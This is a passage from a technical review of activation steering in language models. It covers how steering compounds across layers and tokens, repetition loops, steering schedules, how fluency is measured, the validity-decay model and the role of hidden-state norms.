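Most steering methods add αv at every generated token. When a program steers a single layer, the shift at that layer is as large at token 1 as at token 50. Each token starts from its own embedding, and a vector added to the output of layer 20 changes nothing in layers 1 to 20. For a given text, layer 20 therefore outputs what it would have output without steering, and the program adds one copy of αv. Steering several layers is different, because the state at layer 21 already contains the shift from layer 20 when the program adds the next vector.

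After steering stops, the cache still holds keys and values from altered states, and later tokens attend to them. With a 50-token prompt and steering on only the first 10 generated tokens, 10 of the 60 cached positions (17%) are steered when steering ends. After 200 generated tokens, the share is 10 of 250 (4%), compared with 80% under constant steering. These counts are only a rough guide, since attention is uneven and an unsteered token that attends to steered ones also gets a slightly altered state.

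The text itself would carry damage forward even if someone removed the vector and recomputed the whole cache. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) shows this in models that listen and speak at the same time, without directly editing hidden states. The experiment inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, into a model's recent output and counted how often the model said it over the next 20 seconds. In both models tested, more insertions led to more repeats.

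A researcher could separate the three routes by blocking them one at a time. Switching the steering vector off partway stops the repeated addition. Recomputing the cache from the same text without steering removes the steered states but keeps the words. Steering the model while it reads a fixed, well-written text removes the effect of its own bad output. The experiments on steering schedules described below mostly vary only the timing and strength of steering.

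### How a repetition loop feeds itself

Repetition is the best-studied way in which text makes its own continuation worse. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, fed it the same sentence up to 100 times in a row and recorded the probability of every token. More than 90% of the tokens were more likely in the second copy than in the first. The probabilities kept rising with each copy until they levelled off. They rose faster for sentences that were likely at the start, but they also rose for strings of random words. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) reports the same effect in models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and a single repeated token was enough to start it.

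Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, extended the measurement to eleven newer models and 200 copies. By then the odds in favour of a typical next token in the loop were about 400 to 1 in Llama-3.2-3B and 66 million to 1 in Gemma-2-9B. They also worked out how long a loop lasts. Let Qⱼ be the probability that the model completes one more copy when the text already contains j, which is the product of the token probabilities in that next copy. A loop that already has k copies then continues for at least m more with probability

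P = Q_k · Q_{k+1} · … · Q_{k+m−1}

If a model is repeating a 20-token sentence and the odds are 400 to 1 in favor of continuing the repetition at every token, it completes each further copy with probability 95% and ten more copies with probability 61%. The loop eventually ends if the program samples from the full distribution.

Many programs instead use top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold such as 0.9. If the loop's next token has a probability of at least 0.9 on its own, it is the only candidate. Once this holds at every token of the repeated sentence, the loop cannot end. Half of the sentences that Chen and Wang tested reached this point after 5 to 71 copies, depending on the model.

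They did not study steering, but their criterion suggests how a constant vector could make the trap worse. If the vector raises the logit of one loop token by 2 relative to all the others, it multiplies that token's odds by e² ≈ 7.4. A probability of 55% would rise to 90%, so top-p sampling would leave no alternative. The vector would have the same effect on every pass through the loop, but only on the words it favours. The rest of the sentence would still have to reach the threshold by ordinary self-reinforcement.

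A repetition penalty makes loops easier to escape. Subtracting 2 from the logit raises the required probability from 90% to 98.5%, but many loops exceed that too. Chen and Wang prove that a penalty that keeps growing guarantees an escape under top-p sampling, provided it outgrows the model's preference for the loop over words not yet in the text. A fixed penalty may therefore only delay a loop, perhaps until after a steering experiment has stopped generating tokens.

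#### Loops without any intervention

Unsteered models also get stuck repeating text. With the developers' recommended sampling settings, Qwen3-4B looped in 21% of Chen and Wang's generations on structured tasks such as tables and JSON, and Llama-3.1-8B in 16%. On prose, the rates were 0% and 7%. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) describes looping as having eased with larger models and better training data, then returned in models trained to reason at length. So a loop in steered text is not by itself evidence of out-of-distribution hidden states. Steering may only need to start the repetition, which the model's ordinary tendency to repeat can then sustain.

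Researchers disagree about where those habits come from. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) contrasts explanations based on repetition in the training text with explanations based on copying circuits in the trained network. The usual candidates for these circuits are induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it more likely. The two kinds of explanation are compatible, since repetition in the training text also influences whether induction heads form.

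*Circular Reasoning* (2026) found that as repeated text fills the recent context, the model attends to it more and more, which raises the probability of repeating the same tokens. *LoopGuard* (2026) plots the diversity of the output during such loops and finds a clear point where it collapses. Steered text that reads well for a few sentences and then suddenly degenerates would fit this pattern.

The review *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another possibility, that models repeat earlier text when they cannot identify a plausible continuation. This explanation connects most directly to out-of-distribution states. Strong steering dilutes the signal that later layers receive from the text, so they may often be unable to identify a plausible continuation. But the evidence comes from models without steering, and applying the explanation to steered models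 would still require showing that uncertainty rises before they start to loop.

### Weakening the vector as the text goes on

A model's tendency to continue what it has already written can also help steering. After a few words of Italian, a model will probably carry on in Italian without further steering. Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, tested whether steering could then be weakened. They steered Mistral 7B Instruct towards other languages, safe or unsafe answers, and formal or informal style. Their method adds vectors to the output of every attention head in every layer, so shifts can accumulate from layer to layer. It also uses a separate vector for each generation step.

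One experiment compared steering only the first generation step ("Start"), steering every step at constant strength ("Fixed") and steering with a strength that falls linearly to zero ("Dim"). For example, a prompt asked for two types of desert biomes, with steering meant to produce Italian. With Start, the first token was "Due", Italian for "two", but the unsteered model then continued in English with "Due to the arid climate". Fixed and Dim both gave sensible Italian answers at strength 1, but Fixed at strength 4 gave Italian-looking nonsense. Across the steered properties, Dim usually kept the steering effect with lower perplexity than Fixed at the same starting strength.

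Their adaptive method, Dynamic Activation Composition, chooses a new strength at each step i:

αᵢ = min( KL(pᵢ ‖ pᵢ^Δ), 2 )

Here pᵢ is the model's next-token distribution without steering, and pᵢ^Δ is the distribution with steering at strength 2. The method restricts both to the tokens that are most likely under either one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how much the two distributions differ. If the unsteered model gives an English word a probability of 90% and an Italian one 10%, and steering reverses these probabilities, the strength is 1.76. A few words later, the unsteered model might give the Italian word 90% and the steered model 95%, so the strength drops to 0.02. In the experiments, the strength usually fell sharply after the first few tokens. When Scalena and colleagues steered for a language and another property together, the adaptive method gave the best balance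 of steering effect and perplexity in most cases.

This suggests that constant steering keeps pushing long after the text has taken on the property. But the study calculated perplexity in an unusual way, from the probability the steered model assigned to an answer that the unsteered model had written after seeing examples of the property. Perplexity rose by 26.75 when the steered model wrote the readable English continuation "Due to the arid climate", but by only 5.09 when it wrote nonsense at strength 4. The score mixes fluency with success at the task, and the study did not compare hidden states with natural ones.

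The schedules also differ in how much steering they apply in total. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) defines two more of them. Prefix steering keeps the strength constant for the first k positions and then stops, while exponential decay shrinks the strength by the same factor at each step and never quite reaches zero. Adding up the strengths over 100 tokens, with a maximum of 1, gives:

| Schedule | Total steering |
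|---|---|
| Constant | 100 |
| Linear decay to zero | 50 |
| Random half of the tokens | about 50 |
| Exponential decay, time constant of 10 tokens | 10.5 |
| First 10 tokens only | 10 |
| First token only | 1 |

Linear decay applies half as much total steering as constant steering at the same maximum strength, so any improvement in the text may come from the smaller total rather than the timing. This could also explain the result in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025), which reports that decaying the strength made the text less repetitive than constant steering did. Comparing schedules with equal totals would test whether timing matters. For example, linear decay could be compared with steering a random half of the tokens at the maximum strength.

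### One well-placed change

Timing is unusually easy to study with grammar because the relevant word is easy to find. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B towards a different tense or aspect. They counted an output as degenerate if it lacked a verb or repeated itself too much. When they steered at every generation step, using the layer and strength that worked best, 94% to 96% of single sentences were in the intended tense and not degenerate.

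The next experiment varied which token was steered. Llama had to repeat "It is snowing." while a vector pushed it towards the past tense. Steering only the generated token before the verb gave "It was snowing." Steering the first token of the verb itself had no effect, presumably because the model had already chosen the word. Steering the final token throughout generation gave "It was a day", which has the right tense but no longer mentions snow.

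This looks like evidence that position matters, since the same vector gave different results when applied to different tokens. The degeneration is harder to attribute, because steering for longer also increases the total amount of steering. The position study covered two tenses and only three examples per task. Klerings and colleagues identified the tense of the finished text by feeding it back to the model without steering and examining the hidden states, but they did not measure how far the steered states were from natural ones.

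Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, replace repeated steering with a single edit. After the model has read the prompt, they add vectors to the stored keys and values of one token, at every layer:

K* = K + cᵏSᵏ and V* = V + cᵛSᵛ

Sᵏ and Sᵛ are the average differences in keys and values between prompts with worked-out reasoning and prompts with bare answers. After editing the cache, the program generates text as usual. The paper argues that ordinary steering compounds across layers and tokens into "oversteering", while cached entries stay fixed and so cannot compound. The edited entries do stay fixed, but their effect on new tokens can still build up. A new token picks up part of the edit at layer 5 and carries it into layer 6, where it picks up more. The token's own altered keys and values then enter the cache.

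The results from Belitsky and colleagues don't establish whether the cache edit prevents damage from building up. With greedy decoding, it gave higher accuracy than activation steering in 19 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark. But activation steering mostly stayed within a few points of the unsteered model, so these runs show no collapse that the cache edit could have prevented. The edited models also wrote longer answers, averaging 291 tokens instead of 122 for Llama-3.2-1B. Belitsky and colleagues take this as a sign of fuller reasoning, and their sample outputs support that reading, but repetition can also make answers longer. The main comparison measured accuracy but didn't measure fluency or distance from natural hidden states.

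### Steering a random subset of tokens

*A Coin Flip Per Token* tests whether steering has to act at every token at all. It builds one direction v of length 1 from the ten sparse-autoencoder features that best distinguish texts with the target property. Its main method, Stochastic Token Steering, then makes a random choice at each position t:

h′ₜ = hₜ + mₜαv, with mₜ = 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise

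At p = 1 this is ordinary steering. A variant, Stochastic Block Steering, chooses at random once per text, steering the first 32 or 64 tokens with probability p and otherwise none. The experiments steered Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2 2B toward continuations that were less toxic or that expressed fear or sadness, with p from 0.1 to 0.9. They used the steering strength α that worked best at p = 1.

In Llama, steering half of the tokens (p = 0.5) achieved over 95% of the toxicity reduction of full steering. For the two emotions, reaching 75% of the full effect required p = 0.7. In the toxicity reduction results for Gemma, perplexity and repetition rose steadily with p. Sparse steering therefore gave more fluent text, but with α fixed it also applied less steering in total, which alone could explain the gain in fluency.

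The paper's comparison of the two methods in Gemma says more about spacing, because it also reports the share of generated tokens that each one actually steered. In three of the settings, the share was nearly the same:

| Pattern | Tokens steered | Toxicity reduction | Gain in fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens, p = 0.3 | 29% | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| First 64 tokens in half of the texts | 26% | 0.108 | 0.092 |
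| First 32 tokens in 90% of the texts | 27% | 0.230 | 0.070 |

Placement made a large difference for toxicity. Steering the first 32 tokens of most texts came close to the 0.263 that random steering of 87% of tokens achieved, so the start of a continuation seems to set its tone. Fear needed more sustained steering, with a gain of 0.251 at the same 87%, though the differences in fear within the table are about as large as their standard deviations. These matched settings show that spacing affects behaviour, but the paper doesn't report their perplexity or repetition, so the effect on fluency is unknown.

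As p fell and fewer tokens were steered, the best strength rose, which suggests that a few large shifts can replace many small ones. But steering half the tokens at double strength moves each steered state twice as far from its natural value, even though the average shift is unchanged. If small shifts do little and large ones do disproportionate harm, as activation plateaus suggest, spreading the same total shift evenly across tokens should be safer.

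The experimental settings also limit what the fluency results can show. Each generation had at most 128 tokens, so a slow collapse may not have had time to appear. The temperature was 0.1, so the model nearly always chose its most likely token. This makes repetitive loops more likely, but a repetition penalty discouraged them. As further safeguards, all the main experiments restored the norm of the steered state and clamped its projection onto v.

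*A Coin Flip Per Token* measured hidden states only by the distance between steered and unsteered states at the steered layer. This distance grew with both α and p, necessarily, since a larger α adds a longer vector and a larger p adds it more often. It does not measure the effect on tokens that the coin flip skipped, because their states are unchanged at the steered layer and are affected only in higher layers, where they attend to the altered keys and values of earlier steered tokens. Measuring how damage builds up would require comparing states in those higher layers with natural ones, token by token, as the text gets longer.

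## How fluency is measured and how it falls as steering gets stronger

The experiments on steering schedules mostly measured fluency by perplexity or by counting repetitions. Perplexity can improve while the text gets worse, so how quality appears to change with steering strength depends partly on the measure used.

### Perplexity of which text, under which model

Perplexity is calculated from the probability a model assigns to each token of a text, so a researcher has to choose both the text and the model. One common choice is to score the steered model's output with a different model. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez et al., 2026) uses OLMo2-13B for scoring because steering may distort the steered model's own probabilities.

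Gibberish usually has high perplexity under an outside model, but repetition has very low perplexity. Suppose a text repeats one 10-token sentence ten times. The scoring model assigns each token a probability of 1/30 in the first copy and 0.95 in the other nine, where it can predict the token from earlier copies. The perplexity of the whole text is then about 1.5, far lower than that of ordinary prose. Good writing can also have high perplexity, since an unusual image is hard to predict, and short texts tend to have high perplexity because their first tokens have little context.

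The other method is to keep the text fixed and steer the model that scores it. Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 3 8B Instruct in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*. They recorded the unsteered model's answers and computed how likely the steered model was to give the same ones. At a strength of 1, perplexity rose for almost every steering target and question topic, and they concluded that steering harms the model even at low strength.

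A rise is almost guaranteed, however. If p is the unsteered model's distribution and q the steered model's, the average increase in loss on text drawn from p is

E[ log p(x) − log q(x) ] = KL(p‖q) ≥ 0

and it is zero only if steering changes nothing. Suppose the unsteered model opens an answer with "Certainly" 80% of the time and "Sure" 20%, and steering swaps the two figures. The average loss on that token rises by 0.83, which multiplies its perplexity by 2.3, although both openings are equally fluent. Hao and colleagues say themselves that their measure approximates this divergence. They generated the answers without sampling, so the identity holds only roughly.

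Steering can also lower perplexity on text from other sources. In a preliminary test on random texts from the Pile, a large public collection, strengthening a French-language feature in Gemma 2 2B raised the loss most on a Dutch passage and lowered it most on a French one. Fixed-text perplexity can therefore detect that steering has changed the model's preferences, but it doesn't measure the fluency of the text that the steered model writes.

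### Word counts, judges and capability tests

The type-token ratio is the number of distinct words in a text divided by the total number of words. In "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot", 6 of the 10 words are distinct, so the ratio is 0.6. Ten copies of the sentence have a ratio of 0.06. The ratio is quick to compute and easy to check, but it doesn't measure grammar, so "kettle although seven purple" scores the maximum of 1. It also falls as texts get longer, because words like "the" recur, so the ratios of a 20-word answer and a 100-word answer can't be compared fairly. A related measure, Distinct-2, is the share of distinct pairs of neighbouring words.

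Neither ratio compares one text with another, so a steered model could answer every prompt with the same well-written paragraph and still score well. Macocco and colleagues therefore also measured how similar a model's texts were to each other.

Most recent studies also use a large language model as a judge to rate each text. The rating depends on the judge's instructions. Macocco and colleagues asked OLMo2-32B for a fluency score from 0 to 2, gave "incomprehensible or repetitive" as examples of a 0, and told it to ignore relevance and wider coherence. A grammatical reply that doesn't address the question can therefore score a 2. Human raters following the same instructions wouldn't penalize such a reply either, and they are too slow to read the hundreds of thousands of texts in a large comparison.

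Capability tests measure whether a steered model can still do tasks unrelated to the steering. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered four instruction-tuned models of 2 to 8 billion parameters to refuse fewer harmless requests. They tested general knowledge with MMLU's multiple-choice questions and arithmetic with GSM8K's word problems, and computed a fluency score from perplexity. In 19 of 20 combinations of model and method, MMLU accuracy fell by at most 8 percentage points and the fluency score by at most 1.5. The exception was a trained vector in Qwen-7B, which lowered MMLU accuracy from 62% to 33% and GSM8K accuracy from 19% to 2%. The fluency score worsened by 12 points, which would mean perplexity rose from about 4 to 16.

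All three measures detected that collapse, but milder damage is easier to miss. A multiple-choice answer can be a single letter, so a model could keep its MMLU score even if it could no longer write coherent paragraphs. Gemma-2B solved none of the GSM8K problems before steering, so steering could not lower its score.

### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

Macocco and colleagues compared these measures on steered text from Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters and the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3. They tested a base version of each model, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to answer requests. They steered the models to bring one of 60 concepts, such as "carrot" or "gymnastics", into replies to generic prompts like "Tell a story." For every combination of concept, method and model, they generated 1,000 continuations of up to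 100 tokens, without a repetition penalty. They report that the measures changed little in relative terms when they allowed 300 tokens.

The study tested three steering methods. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) takes the difference between the mean activations of texts with and without the concept, and adds it to every attention output at each new token. Inference-time intervention (ITI) also changes attention outputs, but uses the direction a classifier learned for separating the two groups of texts. Linear AcT fits a map that rescales and shifts the hidden states of ordinary text so that their distribution resembles that of text about the concept. The two alternatives to steering were a prompt such as "You are an expert of carrots" and light fine-tuning on 400 sentences about the concept.

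In the base models, whenever a steering method reliably introduced the concept, the text became less fluent and less relevant to the prompt. Much of the loss came from repetition within a text. Of the three steering methods, CAA best balanced introducing the concept with preserving fluency and relevance. Prompting and fine-tuning introduced the concept more successfully and kept the text more fluent. However, all the steering methods worked better than prompting or fine-tuning on a second task, which was to make the model's continuations of provocative prompts less toxic. These results compare methods rather than steering strengths, so a weaker setting of the same method might have preserved more fluency while introducing the concept less often.

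#### How far to trust the judge

To check the judge, the researchers rated 1,200 of the continuations themselves, without knowing which method had produced each one. For fluency, the judge and the human rater gave the same score in 1,004 of the 1,188 cases that the paper tabulates (85%) and differed by the full 2 points in only 15. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.62 for fluency, 0.78 for whether the concept was present, and 0.46 for whether the text followed the prompt. On 30 texts that all the human raters scored, their agreement averaged 0.82 across the measures. The judge is therefore a usable but somewhat noisy substitute for a human reader.

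#### Perplexity and the repeated carrot

Macocco and colleagues then found that judged fluency had a rank correlation of 0 with perplexity and 0.81 with the type-token ratio. Three of their example texts show how this can happen. The perplexities come from their paper, and the ratios come from counting the words, ignoring capitalization.

| Text | Perplexity | Type-token ratio |
|---|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", six times over | 4.29 | 0.17 |
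| Two plain sentences about carrots as a source of vitamin A | 5.15 | 0.58 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 | 0.86 |

The nonsense has the lowest, and therefore best, perplexity of the three, and the well-formed question has by far the highest. Linear AcT produced a similar loop in SmolLM3, repeating "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". Fine-tuned models had the opposite problem, writing fluent text with high perplexity. When prompted to describe a sound, with "sock" as the concept, one wrote "Softly rustling fabric, like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer", which is fluent but hard to predict. Low perplexity therefore accompanies both good plain prose and the worst loops, and high perplexity accompanies both ornate prose and gibberish. Across the whole collection, these cases cancelled out. Macocco and colleagues cite a precedent from 2020, in which training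 a model to maximise likelihood led it to write predictable, repetitive text.

The correlations cover 48 averages, one for each of eight models under six conditions, one of which is no intervention. The zero correlation is therefore evidence against using average perplexity to rank steering methods, as steering papers commonly do. Perplexity can still be informative in other settings. For example, a jump from 10 to 500 when a researcher raises the strength of one vector in one model shows that something has gone wrong.

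The figure of 0.81 probably slightly overstates how well the type-token ratio measures fluency. The judge's instructions named repetition as a fault, which explains part of the agreement, and repetition was also the main way these particular methods failed. If an intervention produced varied nonsense, the ratio would stay high, and Macocco and colleagues doubt that it will be sensitive enough for subtler methods. The ratio is best reported alongside perplexity, because repetition lowers both, while varied nonsense raises perplexity and leaves the ratio high.

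### Weak steering in instruction-tuned models

In the instruction-tuned versions, the three steering methods barely raised the concept score above the unsteered model's. Most of the text was indistinguishable from unsteered text. Given the prompt "Imagine a world", a steered model described a world but left the concept out. Steering against toxicity still had some effect.

Fluency in these models stayed close to the maximum of 2. That is only weak evidence that they tolerate steering well, because the steering had little effect. A fair test would raise the steering strength until the base and tuned versions mentioned the concept equally often, and then compare their fluency.

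Other experiments have steered instruction-tuned models successfully. Xu and colleagues used ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark in which a judge rates steered text from 0 to 2 on concept, instruction-following and fluency. In the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, a difference-of-means vector raised the average concept score from 0.48 to 1.16, and vectors trained by gradient descent reached 1.70 or more. They changed the residual stream at a single layer and tuned their settings, whereas Macocco and colleagues changed attention outputs or normalisation layers throughout the model. Instruction tuning may well make a model harder to steer, but how much harder seems to depend on the steering method and strength. Nobody has established why, though training to answer the prompt may give later layers strong tendencies that a modest vector cannot override.

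Xu and colleagues combine the three AxBench ratings into their harmonic mean, which is low whenever any one of them is low. A garbled text about the concept might score 0.5 for fluency and 2 on the other two ratings, while a fluent text that hardly mentions the concept might score 0.5 for the concept and 2 on the other two. Both have a harmonic mean of 1, so a drop in the combined score as steering gets stronger doesn't show whether fluency fell.

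### Quality at each strength

*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) plots the quality of summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers against steering strength. The researchers steered 13 models towards or away from a topic, positive sentiment, toxicity or simple language. Each steering vector was a difference of means, computed for most properties from 100 pairs of texts. A judge model rated a sample of 250 summaries for fluency and faithfulness to the source, on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores below appear to come from steering for readability, since the judge's simplicity ratings change with strength.

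| Strength | Judged fluency | Distinct-2 | Judged faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| −2 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| −1.5 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| −1 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.37 |

Fluency falls by 0.05 between strengths 0 and 1, then by 0.48 between 1 and 2. When the steering vector is a difference of means, strengths above 1 overshoot the target mean. The drop is therefore consistent with damage beginning once states leave the natural range, but the match could be a coincidence, since the states themselves haven't been checked. Distinct-2 follows judged fluency closely, with a rank correlation of 0.96 over the eleven strengths that the judge rated. Here too, the main failure was repetition.

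Braun and colleagues describe two stages of damage. At high strength, the summaries include invented facts that suit the steering, such as happy events that aren't in the article. At still higher strength, they turn into repeated words associated with the vector. The table doesn't show that order, since at a strength of 2 fluency has fallen to 0.45 while faithfulness is still 0.69. This may be because the steered property is one of style. Braun and colleagues found that steering sentiment led to many more invented facts than steering readability.

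The same steering strength damaged the text more with some vectors than with others. In Llama 8B, similarity to the reference summaries was stable under sentiment steering between −1.5 and 1.5. Under toxicity steering it fell sharply above 1, and toxic language appeared only at about 2, where the text was often a loop of abusive words. Braun and colleagues suggest that safety training may explain this. The toxicity vector might also be longer, or point in a direction along which natural states vary less, and comparing the vectors at equal strength doesn't show which explanation is right.

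At very high strengths, measures of control also stop working. Topic scores rose up to a strength of 2 and then dropped at 5, because the text had become too incoherent to have a topic. Adding an instruction to the prompt reduced the need for high strengths. In Gemma 12B, steering at 0.5 with a matching prompt shifted sentiment as far as steering alone did at about 1.5. At high strengths, though, the combination damaged the text more than steering alone did.

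Hao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They built vectors for traits such as agreeableness, honesty and power-seeking from multiple-choice questions, and tested them on held-out questions of the same kind. As positive steering got stronger in the 8B model, the share of answers that matched the trait rose until the strength reached about 2, then fell. In the 70B model, the gains lasted until about 6. Hao and colleagues only tested strengths between −10 and 10 because the models wrote gibberish outside that range.

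Hao and colleagues state that out-of-distribution hidden states cause the gibberish, and Braun and colleagues say that the damage "appears to be" a result of them. Neither group compared the steered states with natural ones.

### Do larger models resist damage?

Braun and colleagues found that larger models kept their summaries more coherent and faithful at steering strengths that badly damaged smaller models. They suggest that a large model's extra layers give it more room to absorb the change. Hao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had Llama 3 70B rate the coherence of answers to 540 realistic questions. As strength increased, coherence fell much faster for the 8B model than for the 70B model.

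That comparison gives both models the same steering strength, which may not change their behaviour by the same amount. Hao and colleagues describe the 70B model's curve on the multiple-choice questions as a horizontally stretched version of the 8B model's. If the benefit and the damage both stretch by a factor of three, the larger model needs three times the strength for the same change in behaviour, and it then loses as much coherence. The 540 questions can't test this, because steering had no obvious effect on either model's behaviour there. Hao and colleagues leave the ratio of the vector's length to the hidden state's length for future work.

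The paper's MMLU results contradict the claim that the larger model is more resistant to steering. At a strength of 2, with vectors built from 89 examples, the 8B model's score rose by 3.7% relative to its baseline, and the 70B model's fell by 8.4%. With vectors built from a single example, the scores fell by 30.7% and 60%, respectively. These scores come from MMLU's small development set, so differences of a few points mean little, but the 70B model did worse at all ten sample sizes, which is hard to dismiss. A model could remain coherent while losing knowledge, in which case "resistance" would apply only to the fluency of the text.

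Hao and colleagues attribute the harm from single-example vectors to unrelated features, which averaging removes. Another possible cause is that single-example vectors are longer than averaged ones. Suppose each pair's difference consists of a shared part of length 1 and an unrelated part of length 3 at right angles to it. A vector from one pair then has length √(1 + 9) ≈ 3.2. Averaging over 100 pairs shrinks the unrelated part to about 0.3, because the unrelated parts mostly cancel, so the averaged vector has length of about 1.04. At the same strength, the single-pair vector moves the state about three times as far.

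Macocco and colleagues found that fluency under steering rose with model size, especially in base models, but that larger models also expressed the concept less often. A weaker steering effect could by itself explain the better text. But Braun and colleagues report that larger models were both easier to control and less prone to damage, which can't be explained by a given strength having less effect in larger models. The studies used different tasks, layers and kinds of vector. There is fairly good evidence that larger models write better text at a given steering strength, but much less that they write better text for a given amount of control.

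### The validity-decay model

Xu and colleagues propose an equation for these curves. They start from a question with two fixed answers of opposite character, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. Let P₊ and P₋ be the probabilities that the steered model gives to the two answers. They define

preference = log( P₊ / P₋ )

utility = log( (P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋) )

If P₊ = 0.3 and P₋ = 0.1, preference is 1.10 and utility is −0.41. Preference measures which answer the model is more likely to give, while utility is meant to measure whether it can still give a sensible answer of either kind.

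The researchers varied steering strength in instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, using a personality test, questions about power-seeking and the ten AxBench concepts. Preference rose in nearly a straight line at low strength, then bent and levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell on both sides until it also levelled off, though in some cases it rose slightly at first. Scaling the weight change from fine-tuning up and down in the same way gave similar curves.

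They explain the fall by distance from the activation manifold, and use "validity" for how reliably the remaining layers can decode a state. With α for the strength, average validity for α ≥ 0 is

D(α) = ( 1 + (α − α₊)² / L₊ )^(−p₊)

A second set of constants, α₋, L₋ and p₋, applies to negative strengths. Here α₊ is the strength at which the line of steering is supposed to cross the manifold, L₊ sets the width of the flat top and p₊ how quickly validity falls away. The two measured quantities then follow

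utility = a·D(α) + b

preference = (kα + c)·D(α) + e

where a, b, c, e and k are further constants. With α₊ = 0, L₊ = 4 and p₊ = 1, and with utility = 6D − 3 and preference = 2αD, the equations give:

| Strength | Validity D | Combined probability of the two answers | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 95% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 86% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 14% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 6% | 0.8 |

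Preference first rises because the push grows, then falls because validity drops faster than the push grows. This reproduces the rise and fall that Hao and colleagues found. The later fall depends on the exponent p. At high strength, preference changes roughly as α^(1−2p), so it levels off if p = ½ and keeps rising if p is smaller.

#### Which parts are assumed and which fitted

Xu and colleagues assume that the manifold exists, that validity declines away from it, and that this decline accounts for most of the loss of utility. They also assume that the steering vector is nearly perpendicular to whatever direction carries utility. They chose the formula for D because it is smooth, positive and falls off slowly. They got the constants, including the supposed crossing points, by fitting the equations to the measured curves. They did not locate the manifold or measure a state's distance from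 it.

The equations fit the data very closely. R², the share of the variation that an equation accounts for, averaged 0.98 to 0.99 for utility and at least 0.94 for preference across the interventions tested. But the utility equation has eight constants, so it would probably be a good fit for most smooth curves with a hump and two flat ends.

A harder test uses the constants fitted on the training questions to predict the curves on new ones. For steering vectors, R² for utility was 0.96 or more in 17 of 18 cases and 0.37 in the other. The predictions for preference were worse. R² was 0.65 to 0.80 on the AxBench concepts, and for one difference-of-means vector on the personality test it was −0.14, which is worse than always predicting the mean. For fine-tuned weights, some R² values were far below zero, down to −12. So for vectors, the utility curve is a property of the model and the intervention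 that is stable across questions.

Utility is also an imperfect measure of fluency. It is based on the combined probability of two prepared answers, so a fluent third answer lowers it. Long answers have tiny probabilities. Two 20-token answers with a probability of 50% per token have a combined probability of about 2 in a million. When the answers differ in length, Xu and colleagues optionally replace the total loss with the average loss per token. The resulting figures are not probabilities of whole answers and can add up to more than 1, which makes the logarithm in the utility formula undefined. The model did not generate any text for these curves.

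#### The same equation without a manifold

Normalisation alone can produce the validity-decay equation. Take a steering vector v of length 1 and write s for h·v. The squared length of the steered state is

‖h + αv‖² = (α + s)² + ‖h‖² − s²

If the next step divides the state by its length and then reads off its component along some direction w, the result is

w·(h + αv) / ‖h + αv‖ = (1/√L)·(w·h + α w·v)·( 1 + (α + s)²/L )^(−½), with L = ‖h‖² − s²

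This is Xu and colleagues' preference equation with p = ½, and it becomes their utility equation if w is at right angles to v. The peak is at α = −s because the hidden state has its smallest norm at that strength, not because the state crosses a manifold there. The decline occurs because the text contributes a shrinking share of the normalised state.

This is the simplest case, because real models have more layers after the steered one. Fitted exponents far from ½, or exponents that differ greatly between positive and negative strengths, would be evidence against it, but a high R² would not.

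A state that consists mostly of steering vector is also far from natural states, so the two explanations overlap. Increasing the strength moves the state away from natural ones, usually increases its norm, turns it towards v, dilutes the text's contribution and raises the logits of words related to the concept, which can start a repetition loop. Quality would fall with strength whichever of these changes was responsible, so finding the cause requires experiments that change one of them while holding others fixed, for example by restoring the state's original norm after steering.

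## The separate effects of direction and norm

Adding a steering vector to a hidden state changes its direction and usually increases its norm. Many researchers think this increase causes much of the damage to the generated text, and that rescaling the steered state to its original norm preserves fluency. Dang and Ngo (2026) write in *Selective Steering* that distorted norms shift the distribution of hidden states and make the text collapse. Several recent methods therefore keep the norm fixed. The method in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026), for example, divides the state by its norm, rotates the result and multiplies by the original norm.

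Rescaling a steered state may not help, because most current models normalise the state before every attention step and MLP. This removes the state's length, so the next attention step receives the same input with or without rescaling. The norm matters only when a layer adds its output to the residual stream, where the same output changes a longer state's direction less.

### One formula for angle and norm

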